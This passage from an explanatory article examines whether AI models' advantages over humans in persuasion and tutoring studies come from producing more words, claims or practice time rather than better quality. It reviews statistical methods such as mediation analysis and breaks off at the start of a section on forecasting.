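| Turns per conversation | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Words per conversation | 290 | 330 | 1,900 |
| Claims per conversation | 4.6 | 12 | 37 |
| Claims per 100 words | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Effect (points) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

Several of these figures are approximate. Words per conversation is message length multiplied by the number of turns. The unrestricted AI's message length comes from the first experiment, and the debaters' claim count follows from the percentages reported for coaching.

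By this calculation, the throttled AI wrote only about 14% more than the debaters in total but made more than two and a half times as many claims. It made nearly two claims per message, compared with one for the debaters. Fitting more facts into about the same amount of text did not make it more persuasive.

The number of factual claims alone does not seem to explain the differences in persuasion. When the AI's claim count rose from 12 to 37, its effect rose by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If claims worked the same way for the AI and the debaters, the throttled AI, with 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6, should have led by about 3.6 points. The observed lead was zero, with a confidence interval whose upper bound was 1.6 points.

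So the debaters were more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen better claims, explained them more fully, or relied on reasoning that a count of checkable facts leaves out. The delay or the forced brevity may also have offset what the throttled AI gained from its extra claims. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but in all of them something other than the number of claims affected the result.

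### The case for claim counts

Across the whole study, claim counts nevertheless predicted persuasion very well. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the checkable claims from every message and verify them by web search. Across 13 conditions, which covered different groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

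However, the human fit uses only four groups, and they differed in more than their claims. Elite debaters stated more facts than random laypeople, but they were also better at arguing and had more time to prepare.

The researchers also ran a regression on individual conversations to predict people's final attitudes from the number of claims and whether the persuader was an AI or a human. Without the throttled AI, humans did 0.9 points worse than AI at the same claim count, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +1.1). Once the regression accounted for claim count, whether the persuader was an AI added almost nothing to the prediction. With the throttled AI included, humans did 1.4 points better (−0.1 to +3.0). This reversal fits the puzzle in the table, where the throttled AI persuaded people less than its claim count would suggest.

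The coaching result fits the claim-count explanation better. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, going from 3 claims to 4.6 should have added about 1.6 points to the debaters' effect. The measured gain was close, at 1.0 points, but its margin of error includes zero.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. If people were moved by learning true things, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well. The weaker fit suggests that false claims can also persuade, or that a large number of claims is impressive in itself. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

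Participants' ratings also suggest that the AI's advantage comes from information. Throttling lowered their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by only 6.8. If slower, shorter replies had just made the AI less likeable, that last rating should have fallen at least as far as the others. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when those who had changed their minds had a reason to call the arguments strong.

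The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This is consistent with the AI winning by telling people things they didn't know, although the difference is modest.

### Donations, speech and the months afterwards

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes and had no throttled AI. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence.

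That makes the AI about 2.7 times as effective, although the paper's abstract reports more than three times. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' effect, 10.8 pence, is much more certain (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations.

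Volume may explain less of this result. The researchers cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes. The prompt instructed the AI only to explain what a donation would achieve, yet participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including six that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The largest gap was in helping people form a concrete plan to give. The AI may have had advantages in raising money that a limit on its words would not remove, but the study had no throttled group to test this.

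All four experiments used text, where typing slows people down. People speak much faster than they type, and an AI that talks can't deliver 294 words in a second to a listener. If the AI's lead comes from throughput, that lead should shrink in voice conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and they note that speech also differs from text in other ways, such as the rapport between speakers.

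In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The effects on attitudes had faded substantially for both AI and human persuaders. People from the donation experiment received another £1 to keep or give away, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

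## Can statistics separate volume from quality in persuasion?

Throttling changes how much an AI writes, so researchers can measure its effect directly. Most persuasion studies instead let both sides write as they like, then estimate statistically how much of the AI's lead came from length. They usually use *mediation analysis*, which splits the total effect into the direct effect and the part that runs through a mediator, such as word count.

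Path a is the effect of the persuader on the mediator, meaning how many more words the AI writes than a person does. Path b is how much persuasion changes with each extra word when the type of persuader stays the same. Multiplying them gives the *indirect effect*, ab. With T = 1 for an AI and T = 0 for a person, the equations are:

words = i₁ + a·T + e₁

persuasion = i₂ + c′·T + b·words + e₂

The i terms are starting levels, and the e terms are everything else that affects length or persuasion in a particular conversation. The direct effect is c′, and the total effect is c′ + ab. If the AI writes 500 more words and each 100 words adds 1 point, 5 points of its lead come from length. The direct effect includes quality as well as anything the researchers left out, such as faster replies.

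Researchers can measure path a reliably by randomly assigning people to an AI or a human persuader, but they don't assign how much each persuader says. To estimate path b, they therefore have to compare longer conversations with shorter ones and assume that whatever made some longer had no effect of its own on persuasion. In the equations, this means assuming that the error terms e₁ and e₂ are unrelated. Randomising T makes T unrelated to both error terms, but it doesn't make them unrelated to each other.

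Suppose persuaders who know the subject write 100 more words than those who don't and are 2 points more persuasive, purely because their arguments are better. If knowledge is the only reason lengths vary within the AI and human groups, a regression that controls for length will estimate that every 100 words add 2 points. If the AI writes 500 more words than people do, the regression will attribute 10 points to length, although length had no effect. It can also underestimate the effect of length, because a stubborn listener who keeps objecting makes the persuader write more and still isn't persuaded.

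### Paid persuaders and a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an experiment with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion.

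Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). The difference was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). When the answer was right, people chose it more than 85% of the time with either kind of persuader.

Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Both had just over two turns per chat, so nearly all the extra text came from longer messages. Over the whole quiz, Claude wrote 622 more words to each quiz taker (path a), and every 95 extra words went with about one point of compliance (path b). The indirect effect was therefore 6.5 points, which is most of Claude's lead.

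That estimate is very uncertain. It was statistically significant (p = 0.037) under a standard test, which assumes that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve. A bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and recalculates the estimate, gave a 95% interval from −0.02 to 12.2. The bootstrap is usually the better guide, because the product of two estimates often doesn't follow a bell curve. The interval's width matters more than whether it just includes zero, since it runs from no effect of length to an effect larger than Claude's whole lead.

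Liu and colleagues then tested other features of the text. *Maximizers* are words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". *Boosters*, such as "deeply", are strong but less extreme, and *hedges*, such as "maybe", express doubt. The researchers also scored how positive or negative the language was, then analysed each feature alone and all five together.

| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Indirect effect alone (points) | Indirect effect with all five (points) |
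|---|---|---|---|
| Words | many more | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Maximizers | more | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Boosters | fewer | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Hedges | fewer | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Positive language | about the same | −0.15 | −0.2 |

When the regression included all five features, only the effect through maximizers was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may be related to its willingness to make extremely confident claims, and that verbosity alone is not enough to explain it. They add that the analysis was exploratory and that maximizers may stand in for features they didn't measure.

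The estimates don't support dismissing length. Adding the other features reduced the effect through words by only about a quarter, and it was still more than three times the effect through maximizers. It lost significance because the estimate was imprecise (−1.4 to 10.9), as it had been before.

### Why the estimates are so unstable

A regression separates the effects of two features by using the cases where they don't rise and fall together. If long messages nearly always contain more certainty words, the estimates depend on the few that don't, and a handful of unusual conversations can shift the estimated effect from one feature to the other. Adding or removing a feature can then change the estimates for the rest.

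In the quiz data, the three kinds of certainty and doubt words were only weakly correlated with one another. The more serious overlap was between word count and whether the persuader was Claude or a human. The estimate for path a is about 51 times its standard error. In a sample of 697 quiz takers, that means the type of persuader accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variation in word count. The regression therefore has little information for separating the effect of writing more from the effect of being Claude.

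With all five features included, the direct effect is 1.7 points, but this estimate is less precise than the one for Claude's total lead. Its standard error is 3.6 points, compared with about 1.5 for the total lead, so the lead that remains after adjustment could be anywhere from roughly −5 to +9 points. The experiment established that Claude persuaded people more often, but the adjustment can't show whether it would still have done so at equal length.

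Claude used maximizers somewhat more than people did, but the type of persuader explains only around a tenth of the variation in their use. The regression can therefore compare many human and AI chats with similar numbers of maximizers, so it estimates their effect precisely. Maximizers may have stayed significant because their effect was easier to estimate than the effect of length, even if length mattered more.

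A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, complicates both explanations. DeepSeek wrote 51 words per chat and used maximizers more often than Claude, yet its overall lead over people was not significant. It did better than people only when arguing for wrong answers. In the mediation analysis, its language features helped it by 3.2 points in total, but a negative direct effect of 4.6 points cancelled the gain. Something unmeasured may have made DeepSeek less convincing. This comparison is weaker than the first because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

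Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. Compliance fell when Claude argued for wrong answers but held steady when it argued for right ones, so quiz takers may have learned to distrust it. An analysis that adds up all the words each quiz taker received can't represent this, because it counts words the same whether or not the quiz taker has just caught the persuader misleading them.

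### An AI that sounded less certain than people

The certainty effect did not reappear in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders. Their AI models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's advantage. If maximizers are persuasive, the AI's lower use of them would have made its advantage smaller.

The first result may still be right for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a quiz, since the later study used newer models, asked about policy and told the AI to rely on information. But a general explanation of why AI persuades better can't depend on a tendency that some persuasive models lack.

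Hackenburg and colleagues also entered the number of words and the number of factual claims in the same regression, and claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were. The overlap problem applies here too, since persuaders who write more generally make more claims. The throttled AI's result is evidence against a larger role for claims, since it only tied with the coached debaters despite making far more claims in about as many words.

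### What is a claim worth?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* improves on these analyses by randomising the AI's prompt, which affects how much information the AI gives. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in its experiments, most of them discussing a political issue with one of 19 AI models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion prompts, with strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

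The researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the AI's messages, for a total of 466,769. To test GPT-4o's counts, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The researchers had picked messages with counts spread evenly from 0 to 10, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be among typical messages.

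They then averaged the number of claims and the attitude for each prompt, and fitted a line through these averages. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

The slope measures how steep the line is, and the correlation measures how closely the prompts follow it. At a correlation of 0.99, the number of claims would explain almost everything about which prompts work best, and at 0.05 it would explain almost nothing. Eight prompts are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The slope may be better determined because the information prompt produced many more claims than the others. With one version of GPT-4o, the information prompt led to more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

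Randomising the prompt removes some of the problems with path b. A stubborn listener is equally likely to get any of the prompts, so differences between prompts don't come from differences between listeners. But a prompt changes more than the number of claims. An AI told to present facts may also organise its arguments differently or sound more like an expert, and the slope includes the effects of these changes as if the claims had caused them.

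Another part of the study suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. For a group of open-source models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion. If the slope of 0.30 points per claim applies here, the extra claims account for only about 0.35 points, and most of the gain came from choosing better replies.

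The slope also overestimates the effect of larger gaps in the number of claims. In the expert study, the unrestricted AI made about 32 more claims per conversation than the coached debaters. At 0.30 points per claim, its lead would have been nearly 10 points, but it was 4.1. Later claims probably add less than early ones, although the two studies also used different models and methods.

### Information moves opinions more than actions

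How much claims matter also depends on what the persuader is trying to change. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses.

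The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the least effective way to get people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other strategies. A prompt that let the AI combine every strategy did best, at 23.7 points.

How much people said they had learned from the conversations followed the same pattern. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, average self-reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. A mediation analysis could therefore attribute most of the effect on attitudes to information but none of the effect on signatures, even though both came from the same conversations.

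Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing. The estimated correlation was 0.18, but with only eight strategies, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The researchers suggest that the strategies affected the two outcomes in different people, since attitudes moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had.

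These experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show how much of an AI's advantage over people in changing behaviour comes from volume. But they suggest that the answer for attitudes may not apply to donations or votes.

### Setting the length in advance

Researchers can avoid estimating path b, the effect of length on persuasion, by assigning both writers the same length before they start. The comparison then measures the direct effect at that length.

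In an early study from April 2024, Anthropic compared arguments of about 250 words written by people and by its own models. The arguments covered 56 claims on subjects such as the rules for space exploration, where few people have firm views. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument about it. The human arguments moved readers most, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant.

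The human writers weren't experts, though the most persuasive of them earned a bonus. The AI's score was an average over four prompts, some of which worked better than others, so its best prompt might have done better than the average suggests.

Asking for equal length doesn't always produce it. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked people and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for messages of about 200 words. The AI messages averaged 237 words and the human messages 200. In experiments run in late 2022, the AI messages moved support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4 respectively. Neither difference was significant, so the extra length gave the AI messages no detectable advantage.

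Bai and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, although neither the AI nor the people had an overall lead in persuasion. It suggested that readers found the AI's messages persuasive partly because the author seemed logical and well informed, and the people's messages persuasive partly because the author seemed original. The researchers warn that such analyses have limited ability to identify causes. As in the throttling experiment, readers gave their ratings after any change of mind, so the ratings may partly reflect that change.

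Ties like these were common in earlier research. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pooled direct comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found no significant difference (0.02 standard deviations). But chance explained only about a quarter of the variation between studies, so the near-zero average probably combines settings where AI was more persuasive with others where people were.

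Fixed-length messages also leave out conversation, which makes AI more persuasive. In the *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments, a single 200-word message by GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with it. Conversations contain more text, but they also let the AI answer objections, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. If human and AI messages are equally persuasive, that is therefore weak evidence that people would match AI in a conversation of equal length.

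A newer test found a small AI lead at roughly equal length. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked people to explain their political opinions in at least 100 words. Three AI models from 2025 then wrote versions of the same opinions. The researchers told the models to write 100 to 150 words or, when reworking a person's paragraph, to keep its length. People could edit the AI text but mostly left it alone.

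In June 2026, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading one of these paragraphs. The AI versions moved them 1.4 points more than the human ones. Unrestricted AI had much larger leads in conversation, of 4 to 8 points, which is consistent with volume accounting for much of those leads. But the human writers were explaining their views rather than competing to persuade, and reading a paragraph is very different from a 14-minute chat.

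The AI led by 2.9 points where its version greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, such as the writer's apparent confidence or knowledge, but had no significant advantage where it changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from these changed impressions. However, they did not assign the size of the change at random, and the AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak. Some of the 2.9 points may therefore come from comparing the AI with poorer human writing.

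## Does an AI tutor teach better, or just for longer?

In tutoring, time is part of the treatment. Students learn partly by working on problems, because each attempt lets them recall a method, make a mistake and correct it. With the same tutor, a student who works for an hour will usually learn more than one who works for half an hour. *Time on task* is the time a student spends working. Researchers often count practice problems too.

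An AI tutor can change both how well students are taught and how much they practise. It answers in seconds and doesn't have to leave for another student, so students may fit more practice into a lesson. Its teaching style can also make the lesson longer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared several ways for an AI to respond to students' mistakes. Students practised for 13.3 minutes when the AI asked Socratic questions, which lead students towards an answer, and for about 7 minutes when it gave the answer or an explanation. Any difference in learning between these groups could come from the questions or from the extra six minutes.

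AI doesn't always add much time. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), lessons took 5.75 minutes with AI feedback and 5.59 without. AI can also reduce study time by doing the student's work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths topics that students could easily paste into a chatbot with topics that required them to read or manipulate graphs. It concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and the knowledge students built.

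A count of completed problems can therefore mislead. *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter from the British maths-learning platform Eedi, describes an experiment with about a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised with GPT-4 did worse in a closed-book exam than those who practised without it.

### Three ways to count a gain

Suppose a human tutor teaches one student for 30 minutes, and the student gains 6 points on a test. Another student works with an AI tutor for 45 minutes and gains 7.5 points. A teacher supervises five such AI sessions at once, so each one uses 9 minutes of the teacher's time.

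| Points gained | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| per student | 6 | 7.5 | AI |
| per minute of study | 0.20 | 0.17 | human |
| per minute of tutor labour | 0.20 | 0.83 | AI |

A student with one evening left before an exam should care most about the gain per minute of study, while a school that can't hire enough tutors should care more about the gain per minute of tutor labour. As with dividing by words in the persuasion example, dividing the gain by minutes doesn't show what the AI would have achieved in 30 minutes. If nobody supervises the AI, there is no tutor labour to divide by, so it is clearer to report the gain and the labour separately.

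### One hour with an AI or a human

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave every student the same amount of time. They recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, through the careers platform Handshake, whose AI division funded the study. Participants took a 27-question test modelled on the maths or verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. They spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes and an hour in one of three randomly assigned groups, then took a second test with new questions.

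Students in the AI group typed messages to one of 13 AI tutors, each a general-purpose language model with fairly simple instructions. The AI planned the lesson, answered questions and wrote practice problems. Students in the human group had a one-to-one video call with an expert who had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for at least five years. The control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE.

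| Group | Sessions | Gain (percentage points) | Gain beyond control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors | 2,139 | about 14 | 6.2 (4.1 to 8.2) |
| Human tutors | 140 | 14.9 | 7.0 (3.9 to 10.2) |
| Control | 190 | 7.8 | – |

Northcutt and colleagues used an *equivalence test* to check whether the difference between AI and human tutors was smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 percentage points, in either direction. A non-significant difference in an ordinary test would not have shown this, because a small study can miss a large difference. The tutors count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The AI tutors were 0.58 points behind, with an interval from −2.18 to +1.03, so they met this criterion (p = 0.015).

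The margin is generous, because human tutoring added 7.0 points beyond the control group and an AI that added only 3 would still fall within it. The confidence interval is more informative than the passing result. At its lower end, AI tutors' benefit would be nearly a third smaller than human tutors'.

In maths, the AI tutors were 0.9 points ahead and passed the test, but in the verbal section they were 2.2 points behind, with an interval from −4.3 to −0.1, and did not pass.

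The comparison included only nine human tutors in each subject. When Northcutt and colleagues grouped the sessions by tutor and left out the adjustments for starting score and test version, they could not establish equivalence in either subject. The main result held in other checks, such as leaving out each human tutor in turn, but it depends on the statistical model.

Both groups got an hour of tutoring and the same amount of time to review mistakes. Human and AI tutors both saw the student's mistakes on the first test, and neither saw the second test. The researchers didn't equalise the number of words, messages or practice problems. Students in the AI group answered about 21 practice problems each, but the paper gives no count for the human group. The video calls also let people talk instead of typing.

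The AI tutors probably relied more on practice than the human tutors did. They asked the student to try a problem within their first five messages in 59% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model, while human tutors did so in 10%. Part of this gap may come from the medium, because the first five turns of a video call can be short pleasantries.

Everyone had one hour, so the AI tutors can't have matched human tutors by teaching for longer. But they may have matched them by fitting in more practice. The study had no group that practised alone, so it can't show how much an AI tutor adds to a set of good problems with an answer key.

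Northcutt and colleagues also explored whether faster replies helped. In maths, each ten-second increase in an AI's reply time was associated with 5.2 fewer messages from the student. Ten more messages were associated with 0.52 more problems answered correctly at the first attempt, and ten more correct problems with a gain of 5.6 points. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of only about 0.15 points for a ten-second delay. The median reply time ranged from 1.9 seconds for the fastest model to 31 seconds for the slowest, and by the same calculation even that difference would reduce the gain by less than half a point.

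Across the AI tutors, reply time had almost no correlation with learning (−0.007). The slowest model, GPT-5.5 Pro, produced the second-largest gain. The link between practice and learning doesn't establish that practice caused the learning, because students who learn fast also get more problems right. Mediation analysis in persuasion research has the same weakness.

The clearest difference was in labour. A human tutor spent an hour on each student, while the AI needed no tutor during the session. Assuming human tutoring costs $75 an hour, the researchers calculate that Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest AI tutor to pass its own equivalence test, cost 918 times less per point gained. Their figure for human tutors, $4.81 per point, includes the 7.8 points that the control group also gained. Counting only the gain beyond the control group's raises that figure to about $10.70, but the AI is still more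 than 800 times cheaper.

### Longer conversations in British schools

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi ran a trial in which the length of tutoring could vary. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the results for 165 students aged 13 to 15, who used Eedi's platform in maths lessons at five schools. Students received help whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. Some always received a written hint. The others had a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, which a human tutor supervised. The platform chose between the two at random for each chat.

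A tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it. The tutors approved 74.4% of drafts unchanged. The trial therefore compared human tutors working alone with an AI supervised by human tutors, so it can't show how the AI would have done by itself.

More than 90% of students in each kind of chat got the question right when they tried it again. The groups differed more on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic. Students answered it correctly 66.2% of the time after supervised AI tutoring, 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after a hint. The AI's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised AI was better.

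The AI conversations were also longer, as Bibi Groot of Eedi confirms in *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*, which KRDO reprinted from the education news site The 74. The paper gives an average of 5.1 minutes for supervised AI and 3.9 for human tutors, although it attributes these times to the trial in one place and to a later role-play exercise in another.

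A rough calculation suggests that the extra time doesn't explain the whole lead. Compared with a hint, human tutoring raised success on the next topic by 4.6 points, and supervised AI raised it by 10.1. If the benefit grew in proportion to the length of the chat, 5.1 minutes with a human would have added 6.0 points, so the extra time would account for about 1.4 points of the AI's 5.5-point lead. But this estimate is very uncertain, because the human tutors' benefit over hints could be anywhere from −0.7 to 9.7 points. Students may also have spent some of the extra minutes waiting for a supervisor to approve a message.

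Groot's working explanation is that LearnLM asked better questions. It was instructed to be Socratic, while the human tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it as quickly as possible. But Eedi reports that one tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback the tutor would like to give "if I had more time". Groot also told The 74 that tutors were under pressure to reply quickly so that students didn't have to wait. A tutor with only one student might have asked the same questions as LearnLM.

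The data can't distinguish the effect of better questions from the effect of more questions. The AI's chats were both more Socratic and longer, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions in each group. A trial could test this by limiting AI and human tutors to the same number of questions, or by asking human tutors to teach Socratically with one student at a time.

Without the supervisors, the AI's chats would probably have been even longer. About 44% of the supervisors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a student who had found the answer move on. Several tutors said that students became frustrated when LearnLM kept asking questions. Without supervision, the AI might also have taught the students less.

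The longer chats did not take more of the tutors' time. In the role-play exercise, tutors handled 3.5 chats at once when supervising LearnLM and 2.3 when working alone. The researchers estimate that a tutor could complete 41 sessions an hour when supervising and 35 when working alone. That is about 1.5 minutes of tutor labour per supervised session, compared with 1.7 minutes when working alone, even though supervised sessions lasted more than a minute longer. Only six tutors played the tutor role, so these numbers are a rough guide.

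### Less time than a physics class

In a Harvard trial, students learned more from an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, and spent less time doing it. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the preliminary results. The physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller led the trial and published the full study in 2025. The trial involved 194 students and two lessons in consecutive weeks. One group had the first lesson in class with an instructor while the other worked at home with the AI tutor, and the groups swapped the following week.

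Students averaged 4.4 on the test after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class. Their gain over what they knew beforehand was about twice as large with the AI. Liang reports in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* that the median student spent 49 minutes with the AI, compared with 60 minutes in class, so the gain per minute was about 2.4 times as large with the AI. Longer study can't explain this lead, and if more time helps students learn, adjusting for time would make the lead larger.

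However, the 60 minutes for the class were assumed, as Shimabukuro (2025) notes, while the 49 minutes were time on task. Students in a class spend some of the hour waiting for others or listening to things they already know, so the class may have worked actively for less than 49 minutes. The trial also compared individual tuition with group teaching. Kestin and Miller credit personal feedback and self-pacing, which a private human tutor could also have offered.

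The class looks much better when judged by tutor labour. If half of the 194 students attended each class, an instructor's hour came to about 37 seconds per student. The AI needed no instructor during the lesson, but Kestin began building the website the summer before, and the team wrote detailed instructions for every lesson. That preparation would be a lot of work for one class, but little per student if many courses used it.

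### Time offered and time used

Researchers can match the time students are given more easily than the time they spend working. In the trials in British science classes covered by *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), one group had AI activities expected to take about 30 minutes a week, and the control group had 30 minutes for its own revision. In *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), students using two versions of a maths program had sessions of equal length, but those with the redesigned version were active for 38.9 minutes and the others for 31.6.

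The gap between scheduled and actual use can be far larger. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary-school children in two American districts. The schools planned at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. Children in the control group were supposed to use the AI on their own throughout each session. They averaged 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other, and nearly half never used it. Based on the timetable alone, each child would have been recorded as having at least 14 hours of AI tutoring.

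The other children worked in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The helpers were staff of an after-school program in one district and older pupils in the other. Check-ins and discussion left about 15 minutes of each session for the AI, half as much as the control group was offered. Yet these children used it more than the control group did, by 1.0 minutes per week in one district and 4.4 in the other.

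The extra time totaled about 22 minutes over the whole program in one district and 98 in the other, and Robinson and colleagues found no improvement in reading scores. This is weak evidence about how well the AI teaches, because hardly any child used it for close to the 30 minutes a week that its provider recommends.

Students at one school practised more and made larger gains when human tutors supported their use of maths software. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, followed 635 students who used an adaptive program alone in the autumn and with remote human tutors in the spring. With the tutors, time on task was 25% higher and growth on a standardised test was 61% higher. If growth rose in proportion to time, the extra practice would explain less than half of the improvement. Other changes between autumn and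 spring may also have contributed.

### Counting only the students who used the tool

When many students ignore an AI tutor, analysing only those who used it undoes the benefit of random assignment, because students decide whether to log on.

Suppose a school offers a useless AI tutor to 100 randomly chosen students and not to another 100. In each group, half the students would gain 10 points over the year anyway and half would gain 4. If only the stronger half use the tutor, its users gain 10 points, while the students without access gain 7 on average, so the tutor appears to add 3 points. Comparing everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who wasn't correctly shows no effect, since both groups gain 7 on average.

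In Robinson and colleagues' control groups, the children who chose to use the AI tended to have higher scores already and were less likely to receive special education. Gurung and colleagues cite an earlier trial of remote tutoring in which the effect was 0.05 standard deviations among all students but 0.26 among those who met the recommended amount of use. The larger figure may reflect more tutoring, more motivated students or both.

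*AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* has the same weakness. It reports that pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who didn't, though not significantly, and that students with seven or more sessions did better than those with one or two. This pattern would probably appear even if the tutor taught them nothing, because conscientious students tend to both use a tutor more and score higher.

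Self-selection also affects estimates of how much an extra hour of use helps. *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared one year's students, who had human tutors alongside an AI program, with the previous year's students, who had only the program. The two groups' state test scores did not differ overall. But each additional 3.26 hours of use was associated with a gain of 0.28 standard deviations among students with human tutors and 0.06 among those without. Human tutors may have made each hour more productive, or they may have led the most able students to use the program more.

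Even a sensible rule about participation can introduce selection bias. *StudentBench* excluded AI sessions in which students sent fewer than three messages or attempted too few problems, but it didn't apply this rule to the human tutors' sessions. When Northcutt and colleagues restored 184 of the excluded sessions to check the rule's effect, the AI's deficit fell only from 0.58 to 0.43 points.

Researchers can estimate a tool's effect on users without comparing users with non-users. They divide the average difference between students offered the tool and students not offered it by the share whom the offer led to use it. If the offer raises average scores by 2 points and half the students take it up, the effect on those users is 4 points. This assumes that the offer has no effect on students who ignore it. If students in the remote-tutoring trial who fell short of the recommended amount likewise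 gained nothing, the effects of 0.05 and 0.26 would be consistent only if about a fifth of students had met that amount.

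## How many forecasts and how much research stand behind each side's prediction?

When a forecast is a single number, an AI can't score better by writing more. It can still put in more effort by averaging many predictions of the same event or by reading more before it answers. People can do both too, and some well-known comparisons averaged only the human forecasts.

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the *Brier score*:

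(f − o)²

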